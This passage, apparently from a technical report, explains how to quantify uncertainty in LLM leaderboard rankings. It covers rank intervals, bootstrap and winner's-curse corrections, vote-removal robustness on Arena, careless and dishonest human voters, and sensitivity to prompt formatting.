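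A correction can be somewhat less severe if it accounts for overlap between the tests. For example, Carbon's score is used in 426 of the comparisons, so an error in it affects them all. Avelar Menendez and colleagues simulate the errors of all the gaps and record the largest in each simulation, measured in standard errors. They use the value that this maximum exceeds only 5% of the time as the threshold for every pair. When the scores are independent and equally precise, this lowers the threshold only slightly, from 3.26 standard errors to 3.16 with ten models.

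The choice between marginal and simultaneous coverage matters most when readers pick out a result because it looks striking. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used Arena votes to rank ten models on each of ten kinds of prompt, and gave each rank a marginal 95% interval. They highlight Grok 4 on prompts that ask for something specific, where its interval contains only first place. But no other interval among the 100 contains only first place, and up to five of the 100 could be expected to be wrong. A marginal interval, unlike a simultaneous one, doesn't remain valid after this kind of selection, so the evidence for Grok 4 is weaker than its interval suggests.

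Many users don't need an exact rank. A hospital that wants to try three models only needs to know which are in the top three. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses simultaneous intervals to decide this: a model is in the top *k* if the worst rank its interval allows is *k* or better, and outside it if the best rank its interval allows is worse than *k*. *Confidence Diagram of Nonparametric Ranking for Uncertainty Assessment in Large Language Models Evaluation* (2024) tests top-*k* membership directly, and can also produce a set of complete orderings that contains the true one at a chosen confidence level.

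Human votes are expensive, so some methods supplement them with an LLM judge. *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models* (2024) combines many comparisons by a strong model with a small number by people. The human comparisons correct for the judge's errors, so the rank sets still cover the ranking by human preference at a guaranteed rate.

### Which models could be first

If the only question is which model is best, a less demanding method called multiple comparisons with the best can answer it. It returns a set of plausible winners. A model stays in the set unless some other model is significantly better.

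This needs a milder correction than a full ranking does. The set is wrong only if it leaves out the true best model, which happens only when one of the 426 others appears significantly better. Nobody knows in advance which model is best, so the method applies the same test to each one.

With a 5% error rate and Bonferroni's correction for 426 comparisons, a model is excluded if another leads it by more than 3.68 standard errors. Six models remain on the November table: Carbon, Argon, Neon, Muse Wonder, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. A threshold that accounted for the overlap between a candidate's comparisons would probably exclude the two Claude models.

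The set excludes Claude Fable 5 but includes Fable 5.2, which is one point and one place lower. Fable 5 has 45,315 votes and a margin of ±4, so its 23-point deficit to Carbon is fairly certain. Fable 5.2 has only 5,216 votes and a margin of ±9, so it could be much better than its score. A model may therefore be in the set because it is very good or because few people have voted on it.

### Why bootstrap intervals fail near ties

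A seemingly simpler way to get rank intervals is to rank the models in every bootstrap resample and keep the middle 95% of each model's ranks. This works reasonably well when the true scores are far apart, but it can fail badly when they are close.

Each resample starts from the observed scores, including whatever luck they contain. Suppose ten models are equally good. One of them will still come first, typically about one and a half standard errors above the average. Resampling preserves this lucky lead, so the model comes first again in many resamples and last in only about one in a thousand. Its interval might therefore exclude the lowest places, even though it is no better than the other nine.

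More data doesn't solve this. Quadrupling the number of questions halves both the standard error and the typical lucky lead, so the lead is still about one and a half standard errors and the resamples look the same as before.

Neuhof and Benjamini tested bootstrap intervals and Holm's intervals in simulations where they knew the true ranks. They generated scores for 10 or 30 models, with 10 or 200 results per model. When some models had equal true scores, the bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks only 66.1% of the time on average, compared with 98.4% for Holm's. Without such ties, the figures were 98.4% and 99.9%.

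The next table shows their results for 30 models with uncorrelated scores and a medium level of noise. The intervals are meant to have 95% coverage, and the width is the worst rank minus the best, averaged over the models.

| Results per model | Ties? | Holm: width | Holm: coverage | Bootstrap: width | Bootstrap: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 11 places | 100% | 4 places | 96% |
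| 200 | no | 2 places | 100% | 1 place | 100% |
| 10 | yes | 14 places | 99% | 8 places | 57% |
| 200 | yes | 9 places | 99% | 7 places | 57% |

With little data and no ties, Holm's intervals are more than twice as wide as they need to be. With 200 results per model, the extra width is only one or two places, and it protects against ties that an analyst can't rule out in advance.

These coverage figures depend on how one defines the rank of tied models. Neuhof and Benjamini say that three models tied for fourth place each hold ranks 4, 5 and 6, and they count an interval as correct only if it contains all three ranks. Under the more common convention, all three models would be fourth and an interval would need to contain only that rank, so the bootstrap would probably do better. Exact ties are rare in practice, but models whose scores differ by much less than the standard error behave almost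 like ties, and the top ten on Arena includes several such pairs.

### The rank on a new task

The intervals so far describe a model's rank by average score. Someone with a new task may care more about the model's rank on that task, which can vary widely even if the average is known exactly.

Neuhof and Benjamini also build an interval for a model's rank on a new task. They first calculate a rank interval on each existing task, then combine these across tasks. With 47 tasks and a permitted error of 50% at this second step, they sort the best ranks from the 47 intervals and take the 12th, then sort the worst ranks and take the 36th. If the new task comes from the same population as the old ones, the interval between these two ranks contains the model's rank on it at least 45% of the time. This is 5 percentage points below 50% to allow for errors in the task-level intervals.

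In simulations with 30 models and 200 results per task, these intervals were about nine places wide with 20 tasks and eight places wide with 60. The number of tasks made little difference because the width mostly reflects real variation in the models' ranks between tasks. The intervals contained a model's rank on an unseen task about 74% of the time, well above the guaranteed minimum. Taking the lowest and highest rank seen on any task gave intervals 17 places wide with 20 tasks and 20 places wide with 60 tasks.

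### Leaderboards that people check repeatedly

A 95% interval is valid for one look at the data, at a sample size fixed in advance. But people look at leaderboards as results come in, and may stop testing once the order seems clear. Each look is another chance for an interval to be wrong, and people are especially likely to stop when a lucky streak has made a lead seem decisive.

In *Rank Confidence Sequences*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) simulated six equally accurate models answering 2,000 questions. When the results were checked once, as planned, standard rank intervals contained an error in 3.3% to 3.6% of runs, within the permitted 5%. When the results were checked 200 times, at least one error occurred in 30% to 51% of runs, depending on the test used. An error would have been almost certain if the checks had been independent, but each check reuses the earlier answers. When the models'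 accuracies differed by steps of 0.4 percentage points, the rates were 4.6% and 11.7%.

Khosravi and Huo's alternative, the rank confidence sequence, limits the chance of ever making an error, over all looks together. To test whether A is better than B, it uses an imaginary gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets a fixed share of their current money on A at each question. If the share is 25%, the money grows by a quarter when only A is right, shrinks by a quarter when only B is right, and otherwise stays the same. If A is no better than B, these bets are fair at best, so the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting goes on. Reaching 20 units is therefore good evidence that A is better. Fourteen questions that only A gets right would be enough if there were none that only B gets right.

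To go from one pair to a whole leaderboard, the method lists every possible ordering of the models, including ties. There are 13 orderings for three models and 545,835 for eight, so larger leaderboards need shortcuts. If an ordering is correct, certain gamblers are betting on something false. When those gamblers' average holding reaches 20 units, the method permanently discards that ordering. It then reports only what all the remaining orderings have in common.

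In the simulation with six equal models and 200 looks, this method produced a false statement in only 1.6% of runs. It has less power early on, when standard methods can separate more pairs from the same data. At a single look halfway through six real benchmarks, it matched or beat the strongest standard method on five and separated four percentage points fewer pairs on the sixth. It can also save computing, because an evaluator can stop testing a model once the question about that model is settled. Determining whether each of 395 models belonged in the top three on MMLU took 6.2% of the full evaluation.

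*Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) also uses evidence that remains valid when results are checked repeatedly, and it limits the chance of reporting even one false ordering between two models on a fixed benchmark.

Neither of these methods would work on Arena unchanged. Khosravi and Huo require a fixed list of models that all answer the same questions, while Arena keeps adding models and shows each prompt to only two of them. Khosravi and Huo describe a related method by Gu and colleagues that can use battles between two models, with Bonferroni's correction over every ordered pair. With 427 models, a gambler would need to turn one unit into about 3.6 million before we could conclude that one model is better than another. They also describe a method by Arnold and colleagues that tracks only the set of possible winners and remains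 valid however often people check it.

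## Resampling studies of benchmark results

Researchers use the bootstrap to estimate how uncertain real benchmark rankings are. They start with a table of published results that has a row for each task and a column for each model. They then resample the rows with replacement thousands of times and count how often each model keeps its rank. If the top-ranked model comes first in only 30% of the resamples, its first-place ranking is very uncertain.

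Each draw takes a complete row, so all the models are scored on the same redrawn tasks. Models tend to fail the same hard tasks, so drawing many hard tasks lowers all the scores together and affects the gaps between them less.

### Two models on the same tasks

Suppose model A solves 395 of 500 tasks (79%) and model B solves 385 (77%). They get the same result on 460 tasks. Of the other 40, A solves 25 and B solves 15.

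An analyst who has only the two percentages must treat them as independent, which gives the gap a standard error of √(0.79 × 0.21/500 + 0.77 × 0.23/500), or 2.6 percentage points. With the full table, the analyst can instead score each task as +1 if only A solved it, −1 if only B did, and 0 otherwise. These scores have a mean of 0.02 and a variance of 40/500 − 0.02², or 0.0796, so the standard error of the gap is √(0.0796/500), or about 1.3 points.

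| | Shared tasks ignored | Shared tasks used |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the gap | 2.6 points | 1.3 points |
| 95% confidence interval for A's lead | −3.1 to 7.1 points | −0.5 to 4.5 points |
| Redraws in which B comes out ahead | about 21% | about 5% |
| Tasks needed to detect a true 2-point lead 80% of the time | about 6,700 | about 1,560 |

Both intervals include zero, so neither establishes which model is better. Only the 40 tasks on which the models differ provide evidence about this, and 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 25 to 15 or more unevenly about 15% of the time.

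*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions, since it reduces the error without requiring more data. The reduction depends on how often the models succeed and fail together. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) made 40 comparisons among five small open-weight models and found that pairing cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. In the example above, the factor is 4.3 because A and B agree on 92% of the tasks.

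### How often the listed winner is the best model

A paired test is suited to comparing two models chosen in advance. First place on a leaderboard goes to whichever of many models scores highest, so luck is much more likely to affect the result.

*The Leaderboard Lottery* (2026) measures how often the listed winner is the best model, using data calibrated to the Open LLM Leaderboard v2, a ranking of open-weight models. When the prompts were resampled, the winner was the best model in the underlying population 0–58% of the time. Multiple comparisons with the best, the method described earlier for finding plausible winners, produced 95% sets of 8 to 35 models. A simulated version of Arena showed similar instability.

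These figures are more of a problem for a developer claiming to have the best model than for someone who just needs a good one. If twenty models are within a tenth of a point of each other, the top-ranked one will often not be the best, but it will be at most a tenth of a point worse.

Some rankings remain stable under resampling. *MS MARCO* (2021) describes two leaderboards for search systems, and the top entry on each never fell below third place in 1,000 resamples. The public test set for the document leaderboard had 5,793 queries, more than ten times the number of tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

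### How much luck inflates the top score

Luck also inflates the winner's score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this "winner's curse" with two simulated models that have true success rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. On 500 tasks, the worse model wins 43% of the time. The winning score averages 51.5%, about 1.2 points above the winner's average true rate of 50.3%. When the true rates are 50% and 60%, the better model nearly always wins and the gap is less than 0.01 points.

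Xu and colleagues estimate the overstatement on real leaderboards with an "*m*-out-of-*N* bootstrap", which draws fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. For SWE-bench Verified, with *N* = 500 tasks, it works like this:

1. Set *m* to *N*^0.9, rounded down, which gives 268.
2. Draw 268 tasks with replacement, keeping every model's result on each task.
3. Rank the models on the redrawn tasks.
4. Take the model in first place and subtract its original score from its score in the redraw.
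5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 5,000 times and average the differences.
6. Multiply the average by √(*m*/*N*), here 0.73, because scores from 268 tasks are noisier than scores from 500.
7. Subtract the result from the top score on the leaderboard.

The same steps give a correction for second place, third place and so on.

When models are nearly tied, an ordinary bootstrap preserves the lucky lead in the original data, as described in the previous section. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, which reduces that lead's influence on which model ranks first. The theory behind the method requires *m*/*N* to approach zero as the benchmark grows. With 268 of 500 tasks drawn, the lucky lead still has some influence on the ranking.

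### SWE-bench Verified and 13 other benchmarks

Xu and colleagues used the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard from 27 February 2026. It had 173 entries, each combining a model with the agent program that runs it. Two entries, both using Claude 4.5 Opus, tied for first with 79.2%. The corrections for first and second place averaged 0.90 points, which lowered both scores to 78.3%.

The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redraws, and the third entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues give each entry an interval containing at least 80% of its ranks across the redraws. For both leaders, this interval runs from first to sixth. Xu and colleagues group entries into tiers by working down the leaderboard and starting a new tier when the intervals no longer share a rank. The top tier contains 13 entries, all of which could plausibly rank sixth.

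The top tier has 13 entries partly because the intervals are set at 80%. It would have 24 with 95% intervals and 29 with 99% intervals. The smaller redraws also tend to widen the intervals, because they are noisier than the real benchmark. The tiers are therefore a useful summary of which entries are hard to separate, but they don't have the coverage guarantees of Holm's intervals.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven increases were smaller than the 0.90-point correction. Xu and colleagues conclude that a claim to a new record needs a lead larger than the estimated inflation. However, the previous record was probably inflated too, so some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the other. A paired comparison of the old and new leaders would test the claim more directly.

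In Vals AI's September 2026 table, the leader's score of 97.0% had a margin of error of ±1.5 points, compared with ±3.6 for a score of 79%. The winner's curse is probably smaller now because of these narrower margins at the top, but the gaps between the leading models are smaller too.

The researchers propose publishing the corrected scores, rank probabilities, intervals and tiers alongside every leaderboard, in a report they call RULER. They produced one for 14 benchmarks, including these:

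| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score | Corrected top score | Entries in top tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 (real users' prompts) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 805 | 208 | 77.8 | 77.3 | 3 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 78.3 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 71.2 | 9 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 65.9 | 5 |
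| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |

Across all 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and they exceeded one point on seven. Only two benchmarks had a single entry in the top tier. The two largest corrections were on the two benchmarks with 50 tasks.

### Does the correction work?

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks into two random halves, 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and checked the winner's score on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. Using half the tasks overstates the winner's score by about 1.4 times as much as using the full benchmark would.

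The correction did not always help. On SWE-bench Verified it cut the average error from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following tasks, where each half had only 25 tasks, it cut the error from 7.8 points to 3.2. On the combined LiveBench tasks, the winner's score was only 0.24 points too high before the correction and 0.61 points too low after it. The winner there was well ahead of the others, and the method tends to overcorrect in such cases.

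The researchers simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, so they knew each model's true score. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average. The correction reduced this to 0.21 points, compared with 0.46 for an ordinary bootstrap. But the correction reduced the typical size of the error on a single leaderboard (the root mean square) only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the corrected score still has ordinary sampling error.

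The correction also depends on the size of the redraw. With 12 tasks per redraw instead of 268, the first-place correction on SWE-bench Verified would be 1.91 points instead of 1.12. (The 0.90 above is lower because it averages the corrections for the two tied places.) Xu and colleagues chose the exponent of 0.9 before they looked at the results. Of the six exponents they tried, it gave the smallest correction on all 14 benchmarks, so the published corrections are at the cautious end of the range.

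### How many tasks a benchmark needs

If the leading models are equally good, the expected overstatement is proportional to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the number of tasks. The first-place correction is 1.12 points with 500 tasks, so the constant of proportionality is 1.12 × √500, or about 25.1. Keeping the expected overstatement below *ε* points therefore requires about (25.1/*ε*)² tasks.

| Largest acceptable overstatement | Tasks needed |
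|---|---|
| 2 points | 158 |
| 1 point | 631 |
| 0.5 points | 2,522 |
| 0.25 points | 10,086 |
| 0.1 points | 63,035 |

These numbers apply to SWE-bench Verified with the same entries and kind of tasks. They would rise if many more close competitors were added, because the highest of many scores affected by chance is usually higher than the highest of a few.

Meeting one of these targets also doesn't guarantee a clear winner. With 631 tasks, the top score would be about one point too high on average, but separating models A and B in the earlier example would take about 1,560 tasks.

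### Tasks that come in groups

The calculations so far treat each task as an independent draw, but models tend to pass or fail related tasks together, such as several questions about the same passage.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for tests whose questions come in groups. For every pair of questions in the same group, the formula multiplies the two scores' differences from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. If a model tends to do well or badly on a whole group, these products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error for one of Anthropic's models rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, it nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only 10%.

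To test the effect of grouping, Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark that generates many variants of each problem from a template. A small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when all 100 problems came from different templates, and 9.2 points when they were ten variants from each of ten templates. The usual 95% interval was equally wide in both cases, and in the second case it contained the model's score on the full set only 51% of the time.

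Grouping matters much less on SWE-bench Verified. Across 129 submissions, Qiu found that differences between the 12 projects typically explained about 3% of the variation in results. But even a small correlation can widen the margin of error when groups are large. If the 500 tasks were spread evenly over the projects, the margin of error for generalising to new projects would be about 1.5 times as wide, by the formula given earlier for votes from the same user.

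Detecting a gap between two models takes more questions when one model's lead is concentrated in certain groups of questions. Kotawala gives an example from MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would be enough to detect a gap of that size. But much of the lead came from particular subjects, and allowing for this raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

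Resampling whole groups of tasks instead of single tasks can account for differences between groups, but only if there are enough groups. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects, intervals made this way contained the score on the full benchmark 53% of the time. When the tasks came from one project, the intervals never contained it, because there was only one group to resample. Qiu's alternative estimates the variation between projects from earlier models' results, and ten past submissions were enough for its intervals to contain the full score about 95% of the time.

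*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Messing, which found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small, so the true standard errors are about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as reported.

### Small test sets

The usual margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this method works for tests with thousands of examples but usually gives error bars that are far too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred.

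Suppose a model passes 48 of 50 tasks, or 96%. The usual formula gives an interval from 90.6% to 101.4%, but a pass rate cannot exceed 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 86.5% to 98.9%. If the model passes all 50, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero. So does the bootstrap, because every resample of 50 passes is another 50 passes. The Wilson interval in this case runs from 92.9% to 100%.

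When more questions aren't available, evaluators can reduce the noise by running each question several times. Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, two reduce the variance of the score by a third, and four reduce it by half. No number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from which questions are in the test.

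### What stays fixed in every redraw

Like the error bars discussed earlier, resampling only accounts for the uncertainty from drawing more tasks of the same kind, and it also assumes that the proportions of tasks stay the same. In Qiu's experiments, drawing the projects in SWE-bench Verified with equal probability, instead of in proportion to their number of tasks, lowered the average score by 3 to 4 points. This drop is several times the winner's curse correction, and the resampled intervals do not account for it.

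Errors in the answer key also carry over into every redraw, so resampling can't reveal them, though it may make a narrow lead look less certain. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) studied a test in which models choose the right dictionary meaning of a word. Professional lexicographers reviewed suspicious items, changed 211 answers and removed 56 items. On the corrected test, the best models scored about 95%, and the top three model families were statistically indistinguishable. When scores are this close, a few errors in the key can decide the order, and a model can lose points for a correct answer.

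The wording of each task and the judge's verdicts also stay the same. The intervals for AlpacaEval and WildBench are based on scores that LLM judges gave once, so they don't show how a different judge would rank the models.

The table also contains only the entries that developers chose to submit. If a developer tried ten versions and submitted only the best, the correction for the winner's curse will probably be too small because it leaves out the other nine.

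## Tests that remove or corrupt a small share of votes

Resampling shows how far a ranking might move by chance. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked at the worst case instead in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*. They searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Their aim was to find rankings that depend on very few votes, not to detect fraud.

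### Finding the votes that decide first place

Nobody can try every possible set of votes, because there are more than 10¹⁹⁴ ways to choose 57 votes from 57,000, according to *Study: Platforms that rank the latest LLMs can be unreliable* (MIT News, 2026). Huang and colleagues adapted a shortcut from *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020), in which Broderick, Giordano and Meager applied it to economics research. In a Mexican microcredit trial with about 16,500 households, removing a single household changed the estimated effect on business profits from negative to positive.

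For first place on a leaderboard, the method works like this:

1. Fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes.
2. Take the leader and the runner-up.
3. Estimate how much the gap between them would change if each vote were missing.
4. Remove the votes that help the leader most.
5. Refit the scores without those votes and check whether the order has changed.

If it hasn't, the method moves on to the leader's next-closest rival.

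The third step needs no refitting, because a vote's influence depends mainly on how surprising it was. A model that loses a battle it had a 90% chance of winning falls 0.9 wins short of expectation, compared with 0.5 for a loss to an equally strong model. If the model has fought 2,000 battles, all even except that upset, removing the upset would raise its score by about 0.3 points.

The shortcut adds up the votes' separate effects, so it can miss a set of votes that matters only in combination. Finding no reversal therefore doesn't prove the ranking is robust. Any reversal it does find is real because of the final refit, but a smaller set of votes might also reverse the ranking.

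### How few votes it takes

Huang and colleagues applied the method to past votes from Arena and its sister leaderboards for images, websites and search. They also applied it to MT-bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions with expert judges, and to data from two sports.

| Data | Judge | Votes or games | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | people | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
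| NBA basketball | none | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
| Arena | LLM | 49,938 | 9 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | people | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | people | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | people | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench | LLM | 2,400 | 40 | 1.7% |
| ATP tennis | none | 278 | 6 | 2.2% |
| MT-bench | people | 3,355 | 92 | 2.7% |

Human and LLM judges produced about equally fragile rankings. On Arena, changing which models were in the top 1, 3, 5, 10 and 20 required removing 2, 29, 3, 1 and 1 human votes, respectively, or 9, 24, 9, 1 and 2 votes from an LLM judge. On MT-bench, the LLM's ranking was more fragile. These results don't show whether people and LLMs prefer the same models. Since basketball games have no voters, the basketball result shows that closely matched top teams are enough to make a ranking fragile, even without careless judges.

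Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, ran a similar search on much of the same data. To change the leader, they had to remove five votes on Arena instead of two, and 179 on Webdev Arena instead of 18. When they reversed votes rather than removing them, three reversals were enough on Arena and 12 on Webdev Arena. A reversal moves the gap about twice as far as a removal, so about 24 removals should have been enough on Webdev Arena. Their removal search probably missed a much smaller set.

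### The two votes

The two decisive Arena votes were both losses by GPT-4-0125-preview to much weaker models. One user had asked how to make Python classes that others could install, and preferred Vicuna-13B's answer, which broke off before the end. The other, a student, had asked for challenging C++ projects to put on a CV. That user preferred StripedHyena-Nous-7B's list, which consisted largely of AI applications with no particular connection to C++. Without these two votes, GPT-4-0125-preview overtakes GPT-4-1106-preview. (The paper is inconsistent about which of the two led originally, but removing a model's losses can only help it.)

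Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, which rated the GPT-4 answer clearly better each time. Broderick, a co-author, told MIT News that the voters may have clicked the wrong button, not paid attention, or been unsure. But the search looks for the votes that hurt a model most, so it will tend to find upsets on any leaderboard. Finding two odd votes out of 57,477 is weak evidence of how common odd votes are.

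### Fragile leads and significant leads

The two models were probably tied, which is a simpler explanation than two people choosing the winner. A second experiment by Huang and colleagues supports this. When they removed 1% of the Arena votes at random, 100 times, the leader stayed first in 77 of the runs. When they removed 0.1%, it stayed first in 97% of runs. Randomly deleting 1% of votes shifts a gap by about a tenth of its standard error, so both results imply that the lead was only about 0.06 or 0.07 standard errors. A new sample of votes would have reversed the order nearly half the time.

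On all the other leaderboards, the leader stayed first in all 100 random deletions. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a lead of 0.3 standard errors would usually be enough to produce the same result.

The removal test can also overturn a lead that is statistically significant. Suppose only two models compete, and there are no ties.

| Wins and losses | Lead in standard errors | Wins to remove to reverse the order | Share of votes |
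|---|---|---|---|
| 501–499 | 0.06 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 520–480 | 1.3 | 41 | 4.1% |
| 501,000–499,000 | 2.0 | 2,001 | 0.2% |
| 520,000–480,000 | 40 | 40,001 | 4.0% |

If votes split 501–499, removing three wins reverses the order, but this shows only that the models were tied. At 501,000–499,000, the lead passes an ordinary 95% significance test, yet removing just over 0.2% of the votes reverses it. The lead is real but tiny, at about 0.7 Elo points. At 520–480, reversing the order requires removing 4.1% of the votes, although the lead could easily be due to chance.

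The share of votes that must be removed to reverse a lead depends on the size of the lead, while statistical significance also depends on the number of votes. Broderick and colleagues show that this holds far beyond contests between two models. Both calculations use the same estimates of each data point's influence on the result. The standard error is the square root of the sum of all the squared influences. The effect of removing the worst 1% of the data is estimated by adding up only the largest influences that favour the current result. As data accumulate, the standard error shrinks towards zero, but this effect does not.

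In their conference slides, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings*, Huang and colleagues give a rule of thumb from earlier work that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it. This test is much harder to pass with a large data set. If the votes' influences on a lead follow a bell curve, the figures in Broderick and colleagues' paper imply that removing the most influential 1% of *N* votes can reverse a lead of up to about 0.027 × √*N* standard errors. That is 6.4 standard errors for the 57,477 Arena votes, 1.5 for MT-bench's human votes and 0.4 for the 278 tennis matches. The tennis ranking could therefore pass with a lead of half a standard error, which could easily be due to chance.

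Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench is more robust than Arena because it has expert judges and carefully designed questions. These may well help, but the number of models also affects the comparison. MT-bench has only six models, so 92 votes are about 8% of an average model's total. The Arena data cover 64 models, and two votes are about 0.1% of the average total. By this measure, MT-bench is still more robust, but by a factor of about 70 instead of nearly 800.

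The rest of the difference may come from how close the leading models are. After Huang and colleagues deleted every battle involving Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader took 38 removals. It took 63 after they deleted every battle involving the models in second to fifth place.

Using uncertainty intervals makes a ranking harder, but still possible, to overturn. On Webdev Arena, one model held sole first place in a ranking based on bootstrap intervals, but removing 160 votes, or 1.5%, was enough for it to lose that position. Oyarhoseini and colleagues required the overtaking model's whole interval to lie above the other's. Meeting this stricter criterion took, on average, about 13 times as many changes as reversing the order of the scores.

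### When the worst case matters

A confidence interval assumes that the votes are a random sample. The worst-case test is useful when some votes may be missing or wrong for reasons that aren't random, or when the voters differ slightly from the people a reader cares about. Broderick and colleagues recommend being more careful about applying a fragile result to a somewhat different population, but they don't recommend discarding it.

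Real changes to the data are rarely random, and they can be large. Arena's limit on common prompts removed about 10% of its votes, many times the share needed to change first place in most of these tests. But such a filter removes wins and losses by many models, so it will usually change the ranking far less than deliberately removing the votes that most help one model.

A leaderboard also loses votes when it drops a retired model together with its battles. Oyarhoseini and colleagues deleted the most influential model from the old Arena data, along with the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one by ten places.

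It would also help to know whether a few votes have more influence than chance would explain. *Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) presents a test for this in linear regression, which compares the most influential set of data points with the sets that chance alone would produce. In a data set on income, removing 325 of 32,561 people cut one estimate by about two thirds, which was within the normal range. In a data set of 1,295 sparrows, one bird moved an estimate from 0.011 to 0.219, far outside the normal range. Konrad and Kuschnig suspect that someone had swapped two of the bird's measurements. The test would need further development before it could apply to Bradley–Terry scores.

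### Careless voters

Some visitors may vote without reading the answers. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, simulated this by replacing a share of the votes in the same Arena data with random ones, and tracked the ranks of three models. With 10% random votes, Mistral 7B fell from 36th to 41st, Llama 2 13B rose from 39th to 34th, and Llama 2 7B stayed 21st.

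Random votes favour no model, so moves like these are mostly noise. With 5% random votes, Llama 2 13B fell two places instead of rising. Replacing 10% of the votes typically shifts a mid-table model's score by a little under half its standard error, which is less than a fresh sample of votes would shift it. The five-place moves therefore resulted more from the close scores in that part of the table than from harm done by careless voters.

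Careless votes also pull every win rate towards 50%, a bias that more data won't remove. If 10% of votes are random, a true win rate of 60% appears as 59%, and a lead of 70 points shrinks to 63. The models look more alike, but their order usually stays the same.

Zhao and colleagues had no way to estimate how many real votes are careless. Such votes are hard to find because careful people also disagree. They asked four motivated computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions on five qualities, such as reasoning and writing style. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. A platform that discarded every vote that disagreed with the majority would therefore lose many honest ones.

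It may be easier to identify people who often vote carelessly than to identify individual careless votes. People who disagree about single answers often agree more about which models are better overall, so a platform could compare each user's ranking of the models with everyone else's. This works only for people who vote often. Zhao and colleagues also suggest asking voters to give reasons, and Huang and colleagues suggest asking how confident they are, so that less confident votes can count for less.

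### Dishonest voters

Dishonest votes distort rankings more because they all push in the same direction. Huang and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred dishonest votes among 1.7 million significantly changed the top ranks.

Arena excludes people with unusual voting patterns, and it also uses bot detection and daily vote limits. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) recommends comparing users' preferences with those of known honest voters and limiting how often each account can act. The limit has to be high enough not to obstruct ordinary users.

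*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) proposes verified logins and a check for people whose votes always help the same model, because an honest voter's choices should help some models and hurt others. But these checks work poorly when many people each cast a few dishonest votes, or when one person mixes honest and dishonest votes. Stricter checks may also drive away the honest visitors Arena depends on for prompts and votes.

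## Experiments that change the prompts

Some experiments reword or reformat the same questions, while others ask different questions. If rewording changes the order of the models, the ranking partly reflects an arbitrary choice by whoever wrote the test. New questions may change the order because the models are good at different things.

### Early experiments on wording

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the layout of prompts, such as the capitalization, spacing and punctuation around labels like "Passage:" and "Answer:". They tried ten random layouts on each of 53 tasks. The median difference in accuracy between a model's best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

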